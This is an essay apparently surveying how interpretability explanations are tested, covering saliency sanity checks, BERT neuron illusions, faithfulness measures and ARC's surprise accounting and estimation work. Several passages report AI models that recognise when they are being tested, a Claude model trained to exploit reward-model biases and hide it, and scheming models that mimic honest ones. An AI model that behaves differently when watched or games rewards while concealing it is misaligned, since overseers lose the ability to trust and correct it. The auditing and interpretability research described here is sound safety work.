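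One reason was that the results of the more ambitious work, including their own with sparse autoencoders, had disappointed them. They also thought that researchers without an outside test could easily fool themselves with attractive explanations. Finally, current models already do things worth studying, such as detecting when they are being tested, so there was less need to build general tools in the hope that they would be useful later.

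In the audit of Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on a prompt that announced a test with those on a matched prompt that didn't. When they subtracted the difference from its activations, the model became less likely to mention that it was in a test. They could do this without knowing how the model recognises tests.

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, published a defence of full understanding the same month. He argued that researchers often can't use a model's outward behaviour to decide between the hypotheses that matter most, because a model that is scheming against its developers may behave just like an honest one. He compared mechanistic understanding to a debugger, which shows the state of a program directly and can reveal several wrong assumptions at once, while programmers without one print a few values at a time and guess.

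Gao's other main argument is that future models may be very different from today's, and people who know why a safety method works have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working. He also rejected the idea that the ambitious approach had stalled. Researchers can measure whether circuits are getting smaller at a given level of faithfulness, and he thought the weight-sparse models showed that they were. ARC also wants to explain models' behaviour in full, though it doesn't require the explanations to make sense to people.

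Lindsey and colleagues give a further reason not to work only from predefined tasks. Simple tools may be enough to test whether a model plans its rhymes in advance, but only after somebody suspects that it does. They expect good guesses to become harder to make as models improve. Nanda and colleagues also leave some room for open-ended exploration, with a time limit and a later test on a task, so the two sides disagree mostly about how to divide researchers' time. Barez and colleagues list pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as two of six research orientations in the field.

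The pragmatic side is right that testing an explanation on a task gives a clearer verdict. Once researchers have fixed the task, the rules and the scoring method, they can count successes with and without the explanation, and anybody can repeat the count. But counting can't settle which task to choose, because that depends on what they want the explanation for and which failures worry them most.

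In an experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents audit a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Other researchers had trained the model on documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The model had learned to exploit most of them and to conceal that it was doing so. An agent succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases.

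Agents with a natural language autoencoder could win without seeing any of the training data, and the autoencoder also helped agents that could search all of it. But when agents could search only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the fictional study, searching worked well on its own and the autoencoder didn't help further. The benefit also depended on how success was measured, since the autoencoder helped agents find the hidden motive but didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found.

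Another Claude model graded the agents' reports, using instructions the researchers had adapted from an earlier study. They thought the old instructions gave too little credit for evidence from inside the model, so they added a clause to reward it. They then adjusted the grader until it agreed with two of the researchers on 22 reports, and kept it fixed for all the runs. The added clause is defensible, but it favours the kind of evidence an autoencoder provides.

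## Do explanations that people find convincing turn out to be true?

One way to test whether people are too easily convinced is to apply an explanation method where there is nothing to explain, such as to a network with random weights. If the resulting explanation looks as convincing as usual, then looking convincing is not evidence that the method's explanations describe the network. Researchers have tried this with several kinds of explanation, and the results often looked convincing anyway.

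### Heatmaps from scrambled networks

In the 2010s, people often explained an image classifier's answer with a saliency map, a heatmap meant to highlight the pixels that mattered most to that answer. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested common saliency methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They gradually replaced the learned weights of Inception v3, a network that recognises everyday objects, with random ones, starting at the output and working back to the input. By the end, nothing the network had learned was left, so a map that reflected its learning should have looked completely different.

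GradCAM and the plain gradient, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would change the answer, passed the test because their maps changed. But the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed the same even when the network could no longer recognise anything.

Another test used networks trained on images with shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training images, but it can only guess on new ones because there is no pattern to learn. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the strokes of a handwritten digit, even though the network had not learned to recognise digits.

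Saliency maps look right because people expect a network that recognises a bird to use the part of the image that shows the bird. Adebayo and colleagues got very similar pictures from an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a network.

Integrated gradients, another popular method, produced maps that still looked like the originals after the scrambling, but whether a pixel counted for or against the answer was now unrelated to the original map. The method multiplies a kind of average gradient by the input, so the shape of the picture appears in the map whatever the gradient is.

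A method that fails this test can still be useful. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the result depends on the images. In its experiments, each picture contained more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and separate networks learned to name one or the other. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test. Its maps highlighted the object each network needed and looked different from a random network's maps. For an ordinary photo of a bird, a correct map may look almost the same as an outline of the bird, so the original test can't distinguish them.

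### Meanings that change with the text

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, 2021) found a similar problem with neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. They used a standard method, collecting the ten sentences that activate a neuron most strongly and looking for something the sentences have in common.

The sentences from the question site Quora that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer all asked about the meaning of a song. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described a historical event, and those from novels were about people taking things out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Anyone who looked at only one of these collections would have formed a clear idea of what the neuron does, but that idea would have been wrong or at least badly incomplete.

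To measure how common this was, two people judged each set of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences had been chosen. Some sets came from neurons, some from random directions (arbitrary mixtures of all 768 neurons in the layer), and some from a random draw:

| Source of the ten sentences | Number of sets | Both people saw a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
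| A random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| A random draw | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The patterns were real, since people rarely agreed on a pattern in randomly drawn sentences. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so finding one was no evidence that a neuron had a particular function. Across four collections of text, neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns each.

Bolukbasi and colleagues think this happens because BERT gives similar activations to similar sentences, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to resemble one another. Each collection of text also occupies its own region of the space of activations, which means a different group of similar sentences lies furthest along the direction in each collection. Some directions did keep their meaning across collections, but researchers can only find out which ones by testing several collections.

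The 2026 studies that found most neurons readable used much newer models and, in some cases, harder tests. Still, any count of readable neurons, including Cammarata's 90%, would be more informative if compared with a count of readable random directions.

### Labels for networks that learned nothing

Automated label scores, which measure how well a language model can predict a feature's activity from its label, can mislead in the same way. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia models, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained autoencoders on copies of these models with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B then labeled 100 features from each autoencoder and used each label to judge whether the marked words in a passage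 had activated that feature.

The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model, but the gap was wider for small models. In a control that gave each word a fresh random code every time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance, so the test can at least detect a complete lack of structure.

A random network can have features with good labels because it is consistent. It starts from the same code for "dog" each time the word appears, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to "dog". The label "the word 'dog'" is then correct, but it doesn't describe anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues suspect that much of the structure is already in the text and that the random weights preserve it, though they leave the cause open.

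The entropy of each feature's activity across tokens did distinguish trained models from random ones. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if those layers hold more abstract features. In random models, it was generally lower and didn't rise in this way. High entropy isn't a good sign on its own, though, because the control with fresh codes also had it.

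Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is weak evidence that a sparse autoencoder has succeeded, and that researchers should routinely report the score for a random network next to it. They don't conclude that sparse autoencoders fail on trained models.

### How well do people understand single units?

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) directly tested people's understanding of individual units in image classifiers. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that barely activate it, then had to say which of two new images activates it more. Guessing would be right half the time. More than 1,900 online workers gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units from nine models, and about 76,000 of the answers passed the quality checks.

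When the examples were photos, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for all nine models. The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. None was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old, and the newest designs were slightly harder to understand.

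The 80% accuracy is also less impressive because the two new images were the most extreme available. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two of the models with slightly less extreme images, from around the 99th percentile of activation, accuracy dropped sharply. People had learned to recognise what activates a unit most, but this told them much less about how the unit responds to other images.

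Artificial images that researchers generate to activate a unit as strongly as possible helped people less than ordinary photos did, even though they can look like a direct view of what the unit detects. In the harder test, people who saw them did little better than chance.

In 2026, Cammarata retrained GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, and got almost entirely readable neurons in its last layer. His result doesn't contradict this study, because he changed the architecture and measured something different. A forced choice between moderately activating images would be a good way to check his result.

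### Do explanations help people predict a model?

Barez and colleagues recommend a prediction test for explanations in general. Researchers show people an explanation, ask them to predict the model's behaviour on new inputs, and compare their accuracy with what people achieve without it. It matters who takes part, because an interpretability specialist may understand an explanation that baffles a medical expert, and vice versa.

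Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a test like this on the reasons that GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, wrote for its own answers. Their 28 participants saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and had to predict its answer to a related question. They made predictions first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it:

| | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
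|---|---|---|
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Confidence rose a lot, but only about 14 more answers in 700 were right, a difference that could easily be chance. Some of the extra confidence may come from seeing the question again. Hong and Roth describe the accuracy gains as modest and uneven.

The explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also covered the new question. They could mislead people when they included a persuasive detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Language models given the same test gained much more accuracy than people did, but they agreed with the human predictions only about 60% of the time, so they would have been a poor substitute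 for the participants.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used the same idea to test tools that read a model's activations, but with an AI model making the predictions. They first collected thousands of odd behaviours and looked for their causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, was shown a short piece of code and usually answered that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the real range is 2 to 11. An AI investigator suspected that the names of the function's two inputs, "max" and "min", were misleading the model. Renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the errors from 26 in 30 answers to 1 in 30.

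The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, then read conversations like this one and estimated whether a given edit would change the behaviour. In some runs it could also consult sparse autoencoder features, a natural language autoencoder, or an "activation oracle" (a model that answers questions about another model's activations). None of the three tools improved its predictions, nor did they help when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro was the predictor.

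The tools' outputs nearly always included both the cause and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. In only 0.6% of the cases where an edit had an effect was the cause described as causing the behaviour in the natural language autoencoder's output. A reader who saw "max and min" and "wrong range" in the same description could easily feel that it explained the mistake.

The tools may work better for other tasks. Similar ones have helped uncover hidden motives researchers had trained into a model, where a suspicious word may appear in the output with no source in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues also didn't let the predictor run experiments, since that would have revealed the answer. Some of the effects may be impossible to predict without running them.

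### Thousands of explanations that pass the same test

The explanations discussed so far failed when someone checked them properly, but Méloux and colleagues found that too many explanations can pass. Thousands of labelled sub-networks fitted their small exclusive-or network equally well. In statistical terms, the explanation wasn't identifiable, meaning that the data couldn't single out one answer.

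The textbook exclusive-or network shows how a labelling can fail. The hidden unit h1 has the value 0, 1 or 2. Depending on the cut-off we choose to turn this into yes or no, h1 can mean "at least one input is 1" or "both inputs are 1". The second reading fails because h1 and the other hidden unit, h2, would then both be "no" for (0, 0) and for (0, 1), so they couldn't explain why the outputs differ. In the networks that Méloux and colleagues trained, far more readings passed this kind of check.

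They also started with an algorithm and searched the network for units that could be carrying it out. To test each explanation, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm and made the matching change in the network. An explanation passed only if the two gave the same output every time. They tried only two algorithms on the exclusive-or network and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

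As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of labelled sub-networks rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled sub-network, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one either.

Large models may have fewer competing explanations than small ones. Networks had fewer explanations when they had to learn several logic functions at once, at least up to four, and a language model has to learn a huge number of things. But in a larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 sub-networks that could each do those layers' part of the task.

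Some of these conflicts are harmless. A network may contain a spare copy of a mechanism, so two different sub-networks can do the same job. Valid explanations can also describe one mechanism at different levels or from different sides, as the two accounts of group-operation networks turned out to do. Méloux and colleagues tried to rule out differences of level by fixing both the behaviour and the kind of explanation. Two different labellings of the same units are the hardest to reconcile, because they differ on what the rest of the network uses those units for.

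### Three measures of faithfulness with three winners

Researchers who agree that an explanation should be faithful can still disagree about how to measure faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that three existing measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

Their proof is an example with four unnamed features. Suppose the features are four good points in a loan application, and a network gives the full application a score of 20. The score drops when some of the good points are missing:

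| Good points in the application | Score |
|---|---|
| All four | 20 |
| All except income | 8 |
| All except savings | 17 |
| All except job | 18 |
| All except address | 19 |
| Income and savings only | 1 |
| Savings and job only | 7 |
| Job and address only | 6 |
| Income and address only | 5 |

Three explanations, A, B and C, each give every good point a number for its importance. The two good points with the highest numbers are the explanation's main reasons. The three measures are:

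- **Infidelity:** compare each importance with the drop in score when only that good point is missing, and average the squared differences. Lower is better.
- **Sufficiency:** keep only the main reasons and see how far the score drops. Lower is better.
- **Comprehensiveness:** remove the main reasons and see how far the score drops. Higher is better.

Explanation B gives income, savings, job and address the numbers 2, 4, 3 and 1. The real drops are 12, 3, 2 and 1, so B is off by 10, 1, 1 and 0. The squares of these errors add up to 102, and their average is 25.5. B's main reasons are savings and job. With only those two, the score is 7, a drop of 13. Without them, with only income and address left, the score is 5, a drop of 15.

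| Explanation | Importance (income, savings, job, address) | Main reasons | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | Income, savings | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | Savings, job | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | Job, address | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation does best on one measure. A gives the exact effect of losing any one good point, but income and savings add almost nothing to the score without the other two. If the score were a simple sum with the same four drops, A would do best on all three measures. The measures rank the explanations differently because the good points affect the score in combination, as features in neural networks often do.

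Shanklin and colleagues don't think one measure is right and the others are wrong. The explanation "The main reasons were savings and job" could mean either that the decision depended on those factors or that they were enough to produce it. Which claim to test depends on what the explanation is for.

One case study is about refusals of credit. A US lender that turns down an applicant has to state the "principal reasons". The official guidance forbids leaving out a principal reason, but it doesn't require the lender to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It also allows more than one method of choosing the reasons, so the law narrows the choice of measure but doesn't dictate a single one.

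### What can refute a convincing explanation?

Šekrst and Geld compare explanations of AI models to the Mechanical Turk, Wolfgang von Kempelen's 18th-century chess machine, which had a human player hiding inside. Kempelen showed audiences the gears, which Šekrst and Geld think was the most convincing part of the act. A spectator would have learned a lot more by jamming a gear in the middle of a game than by only looking.

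Interventions on a network can also test an explanation. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Haiku's Texas features with California ones, the model could have kept answering "Austin", which would have been evidence against their explanation.

Passing such a test doesn't prove that an explanation is true. Researchers have argued about "dormant pathways", parts of a network that could affect the output but normally don't. Suppose one unit is 1 for prompts about France and 0 for prompts about Italy, but has no effect on the answer. Another unit is always 0 but would change the answer if switched on. A researcher who treats the two units as one feature will find that it tracks the country and that changing it changes the answer. Both findings are correct, but the network never uses this feature to choose its answer.

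Méloux and colleagues recount that Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues raised this problem in 2023 about a popular method of finding features. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied, in part, that the features still let people predict and control the model. That is a fair defence if prediction and control are the goal, but it doesn't show how the network normally works.

Testing predictions on new inputs can also rule out a plausible explanation. In the study by Karvonen and colleagues, the AI investigator had judged every proposed cause promising enough to test. Many failed because editing the prompt changed how often the behaviour occurred by at most 15 percentage points. A reader who saw only the list of proposed causes would have had trouble telling which had failed.

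### What is left for subjective judgement?

*Evaluating Explanations* distinguishes qualities that researchers value in an explanation from qualities that make it more likely to be true. A feeling of insight seems to belong in the first group, since it can grow a lot while accuracy hardly changes. The feeling can still help a researcher decide what to test next, but perhaps less than it seems to. Karvonen and colleagues re-examined four discoveries that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had made with natural language autoencoders, including the mistranslated training data behind the Russian answers, and found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

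Simplicity is a reasonable way to choose between explanations that have passed the same tests. It can't replace the tests, because a very simple explanation, such as the outline of a bird, can be produced even for a network that has learned nothing.

Researchers can test whether a particular reader understands an explanation. If the reader understands it perfectly and still predicts the network's answer incorrectly, the explanation is at fault.

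The reader's purpose has the strongest claim to a permanent role in judging explanations, because it determines what an explanation has to get right. A borrower who may soon lose their job wants to know how much that alone would lower their score, and explanation A gives exactly the right number. An auditor who wants to know which two good points come closest to justifying the loan on their own should prefer explanation B. Once each reader has said what they want to know, we can use the network's scores to tell which of the three explanations is best for them.

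## Can an explanation be scored without a human reader?

Some purposes don't require a human reader. If someone only wants to know how often a network will do something, a computer could read the explanation and return a number. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, has built its research programme on this idea. It thinks proof is too strict for large networks, and it doesn't expect people to understand its explanations. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, an explanation could be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, as long as it helps an algorithm estimate the network's behaviour accurately.

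### Assuming there is no structure until someone finds it

Compact proofs gave weak guarantees because they had to allow for every way small errors might line up. ARC sees this as an example of how hard it is to prove that something has no structure. The digits of π look random, so about one in ten should be a 0. Proving this would require ruling out every possible hidden pattern in an endless list of digits, and in 2024 ARC counted it among the problems that mathematicians consider out of reach.

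A heuristic explanation is an estimate based on the structure people have pointed out so far. It assumes there is no other structure, and it changes if someone points out more. For π, the estimate is that each digit appears one time in ten.

The Alignment Research Center gives a small example of revising an estimate. A circuit outputs TRUE if "x1 and x2" and "x2 and x3" are both TRUE, and each of the three inputs is TRUE half the time. Each pair is TRUE a quarter of the time, so if the pairs are unrelated, the circuit outputs TRUE 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 of the time. But both pairs contain x2, so the circuit needs only three inputs to be TRUE, and noticing this raises the estimate to 1/8.

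Interpretability researchers already reason like this. When they find that one neuron in an image network detects curves and feeds a later curve detector, they assume that no third neuron cancels the signal until someone finds one. To prove it, they would have to check all the other neurons.

ARC tried the approach on the network that finds the largest of four numbers. Its heuristic explanation roughly follows the cubic proof, but it estimates the leftover errors instead of assuming the worst about them. Its estimates were much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees were. But a heuristic estimate can be too high as well as too low. If thousands of small errors add up instead of canceling out, an estimate that treats them as random will be wrong, while a proof would still be valid.

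### Surprise accounting

ARC grades heuristic explanations by how surprising a network's behaviour still is to someone who has the explanation. It measures this in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts the coincidences that the explanation relies on. If the explanation depends on a yes-or-no fact about the network that was equally likely to be true or false, that fact adds one bit. The second term measures what the explanation leaves to chance. An outcome with probability p under the explanation adds log2(1/p) bits to the total, and a lower total is better.

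ARC's worked example is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. The same inputs go into a top half and a bottom half, which have seven gates each, and a final gate combines the two results. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, and an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one is. NOT gates, which reverse a value, appear throughout. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

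Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs could have been TRUE or FALSE, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

Stating that the final gate is an OR takes one bit, because it could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so encoding each TRUE now takes only log2(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits. All 256 of them take 106.25 bits, which brings the total to 107.25 bits.

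The NOT gates also have a pattern. In the first layer, exactly one gate in each corresponding pair has a NOT, so the two halves of the circuit start with opposite values. In every later layer, the NOT gates are in the same places in both halves. Two corresponding gates keep the values opposite if one is an AND and the other an OR, but if they are the same type, the link disappears. The explanation doesn't yet include the types of these gates, so the two cases are counted as equally likely, and the correlation between the halves shrinks from −1 to −0.5, −0.25 and finally −0.125. This remaining correlation lowers the chance that both inputs to the final gate are FALSE from 25% to about 21.9%, so the circuit should output TRUE about 78.1% of the time. The pattern covers 15 pairs of positions and takes 15 bits to describe.

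Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. There are seven such pairs, which use seven bits. By De Morgan's laws, "not (A and B)" means the same as "not A, or not B", so the two halves are now exact opposites. One half is always TRUE, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE.

| What the explanation includes | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
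|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| That and the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| All that and the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

A complete set of traces would score no better than no explanation. The traces would leave no uncertainty about the result, but they would consist of 256 separate checks that all came out TRUE for no apparent reason, so the 256 bits would move from the second term to the first. Surprise accounting therefore penalises the traces without needing a reader to judge whether they are tedious.

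ARC also has a way to tell when to stop looking for a better explanation. Its researcher built the circuit by choosing the top half at random, making a negated copy for the bottom half, and joining them with an OR gate. That fixed 23 choices that would otherwise have been random, and the total surprise was also 23. When the two numbers match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. By this standard, a lookup table can be a good explanation of facts that a network has memorised, such as capital cities, as long as no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

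Surprise accounting resembles description length, which also scores an explanation by adding its size to the size of what it leaves unexplained, but it counts coincidences instead of words. De Morgan's laws add nothing to the total surprise, even for a reader who has never heard of them, because they hold for every circuit. Description length can depend on the reader's vocabulary, as in the leap-year example, where learning one term changed which explanation was shorter.

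ARC hopes to find explanations automatically with gradient descent. This method, which is also used to train neural networks, makes many small changes that each improve a score. The circuit suggests one difficulty. Noticing the NOT gates takes 15 bits and saves only slightly more than 15, so a search for quick improvements would gain little from this step, even though the last step doesn't work without it.

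### Competing with random sampling

Since 2025, ARC has mostly used a second test, which is easier to apply. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on N random inputs and take the average. This requires no understanding of the network, and the typical error is predictable:

typical squared error = variance of the output ÷ N

ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that an explanation can always do at least this well. Under this conjecture, every network has an explanation, no longer than roughly its list of weights, that an algorithm can use to estimate the network's average output. For any N, the algorithm may take about as long as N runs of the network, and its squared error must be no larger than the formula gives. The algorithm must also be mechanistic, which loosely means that it deduces the answer from the network's structure.

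Explanations should help most with rare events. In the Alignment Research Center's example, a program labels a model's output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each holds for one input in a million, and the model's structure shows that they are independent, so the chance of a catastrophe is 10^−18. Estimating this by sampling would take about 10^18 runs, or 32 years at a billion runs per second. Estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them takes only about three million samples.

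The estimate holds only if the three conditions are independent. If a single trigger causes all three, a catastrophe could happen once in a million inputs, a trillion times as often as estimated.

An explanation doesn't have to give a reason for everything. Suppose a circuit with 100 inputs outputs TRUE 49% of the time, when a simple estimate would be 50%. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. If only the first ten inputs matter, there are just 1,024 combinations to check, and the circuit may output TRUE for 49% of them by chance. An explanation can't give a reason for that, but it can include the fact that the other 90 inputs don't matter, which lets an algorithm check the 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer.

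ARC's first version of the principle had a loophole. An "explanation" could contain the network's correct average output, and the algorithm could copy it. The revised principle closes this loophole by giving the network a second input, called the context. Someone fixes the explanation, then picks a context at random, and the algorithm has to estimate the average output for that context. If the context is 100 bits long, there are about 10^30 possible contexts, so no short explanation could list the answers for all of them.

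"Mechanistic" still has no formal definition. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center, gives a rule of thumb that a mechanistic algorithm never assumes unseen behaviour resembles the behaviour it has seen. Suppose a network has about a million possible inputs and its known structure suggests an average output of 0. An algorithm tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1, but a mechanistic algorithm would change its estimate only for those 100 inputs and put the average at about 0.0001.

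That seems perverse, and it would be badly wrong if the network always outputs 1. ARC thinks there would then be a short explanation of why the network does so, and that the algorithm can't give the right answer until someone supplies that explanation. The rule is strict because ARC is worried about models that behave well in every test but badly elsewhere.

### Results on random networks

In 2025, ARC reported mechanistic algorithms that compete with sampling on several problems with random components, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true. Its most detailed result is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), which studies neural networks made only of ordinary layers, with random weights and random inputs.

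The algorithm starts with a statistical summary of the inputs and uses the weights to work out a similar summary for each layer in turn, without running any input through the network. The simplest version tracks the average activation of each unit, and more detailed versions also track how pairs, triples or larger groups of units vary together. The algorithm's answer is the average it computes for the last layer.

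Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks of a fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, the best version needs fewer operations than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width, if the network is wide enough and the required error is small. The proof doesn't cover relu, but in experiments on relu networks with 256 units per layer, their best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

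The method was especially good at rare events. In one test, it used about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, which would almost always miss an event with a probability of around one in 570,000. For events that rare, the method's typical error was less than 30%.

These networks have learned nothing, so there is no behaviour to explain in the usual sense. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares the result to the first part of a proof by induction, which shows that a statement holds for the first case. The second part shows that if the statement holds for any case, it also holds for the next. A random network is the first case because training starts from one. For the second part, ARC would have to update its estimates after each step of training, which Hilton expects to be much harder.

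The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also invited other people to improve on its algorithm. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) describes a contest to estimate the average outputs of random networks from their weights. AIcrowd ran the contest and scored each entry by its squared error, with a bonus for using less computation. Entrants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

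The first main phase used networks with 32 layers, and the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. For example, *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes an entry that used the same carefully spaced test inputs for every network, regardless of the network's weights, and scored 4.2 times better than ordinary random sampling. For the second phase, which closed on 17 October 2026, the organisers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep to make methods like ARC's more competitive.

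The contest can't refute the matching sampling principle, because a good mechanistic method might exist even if nobody has found it. A mathematical counterexample could, and one has already refuted a stronger version of the principle, ARC's conjecture that mechanistic methods can always do slightly better than sampling. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model found a case where this is impossible. The paper also presents methods that beat sampling by the hoped-for margin in several special cases. The counterexample doesn't settle whether mechanistic methods can always at least match sampling.

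### AlgZoo

The real goal is to explain trained networks, and even tiny ones are difficult. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters and invited other researchers to explain them. The largest network ARC's researchers had more or less fully understood had 32 parameters, according to ARC's *AlgZoo*. They had put a lot of work into one with 432 parameters but failed to understand it as fully.

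The networks they studied most read a list of numbers one at a time, updating a few hidden units after each, and then pick out the position of the second-largest number. The smallest network has ten parameters and reads only two numbers, so the second-largest is the smaller of the two. It makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries.

A version that ARC built by hand shows how such a network can work. After it has read both numbers, a and b, its two hidden units have these values:

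h1 = relu(b − a)

h2 = relu(a − b)

The first position's score is h1 − h2, and the second's is h2 − h1. For the numbers 3 and 5, h1 is 2 and h2 is 0, so the first position wins by 2 to −2, which is correct because 3 is smaller. This version uses the same hidden units as the comparing version of the exclusive-or network, and it is never wrong unless the numbers are equal.

The trained network has messier weights. ARC divided its possible inputs into six regions and found that in two of them, the network responds to the two numbers with equal strength to within about one part in 2,000. It therefore makes mistakes only when the numbers are very close together. From this, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The calculation took a handful of operations instead of tens of thousands of samples.

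The total surprise is about 40 bits:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten parameters and the rough sizes of four of them
- 4 bits for which number has more influence in each of four regions
- 22 bits for the near-equality in the other two regions

ARC's test for full understanding is whether the surprise matches the amount of selection that training applied, and ARC thinks it plausibly does here. But ARC wouldn't accept the same region-by-region method for a much deeper network. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so the surprise would soon exceed the number of bits in the weights.

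The 32-parameter network takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of checks and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling, but was less sure that this amounted to full understanding.

The 432-parameter network has 16 hidden units, reads ten numbers, and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what five of the units do. One holds approximately the largest number so far minus the latest number, and others do the same but leave one earlier number out of the maximum. Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the new maximum is the second-largest number. ARC used this idea to build by hand a network that is right 99% of the time.

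By ARC's own standard, this explanation was incomplete, though many interpretability researchers would find it satisfying. ARC had no good way to calculate the 95.3% from the weights, because most of the other 11 units have denser connections and it couldn't match most of the trained network's units to those in its 22-unit handmade network. It also hadn't accounted for how its approximations add up. ARC said that matching sampling on this network would be a major breakthrough, and made it a public challenge. A few months later, it still described the problem for trained networks as challenging, "even for tiny models".

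This doesn't contradict the studies that found most neurons in large models readable, because ARC is testing whether an explanation accounts for the whole network's accuracy. Still, ARC has a good argument that researchers who want to account for everything a large model does should first be able to do so easily for a network with a few hundred parameters.

### From good estimates to safe models

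ARC wants to record structure as training adds it to a model, turn that structure into an explanation, and use the explanation to estimate how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe. Developers would then train the model until the estimate was acceptably low. Winer, who speaks for himself and not for ARC, acknowledges gaps at nearly every stage of this plan.

Even if an explanation exists, someone has to find it. ARC hopes to build it alongside the model, using about as much computing power as the training itself. It makes sense to watch the training because studying the finished network may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing except how it behaves. If a network's weights were like that, nobody could work out its structure from them.

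It isn't clear what form the explanation should take. Winer uses the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without human examples. The rules of its games, the training program and a random starting number form a short, complete description of it. But this description is nearly useless for quick estimates, because anyone who had only that would have to repeat the training. Winer suggests a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before. He also writes that ARC has no non-trivial example of this kind that it fully understands, and that continued failure to find one "will be a huge red flag".

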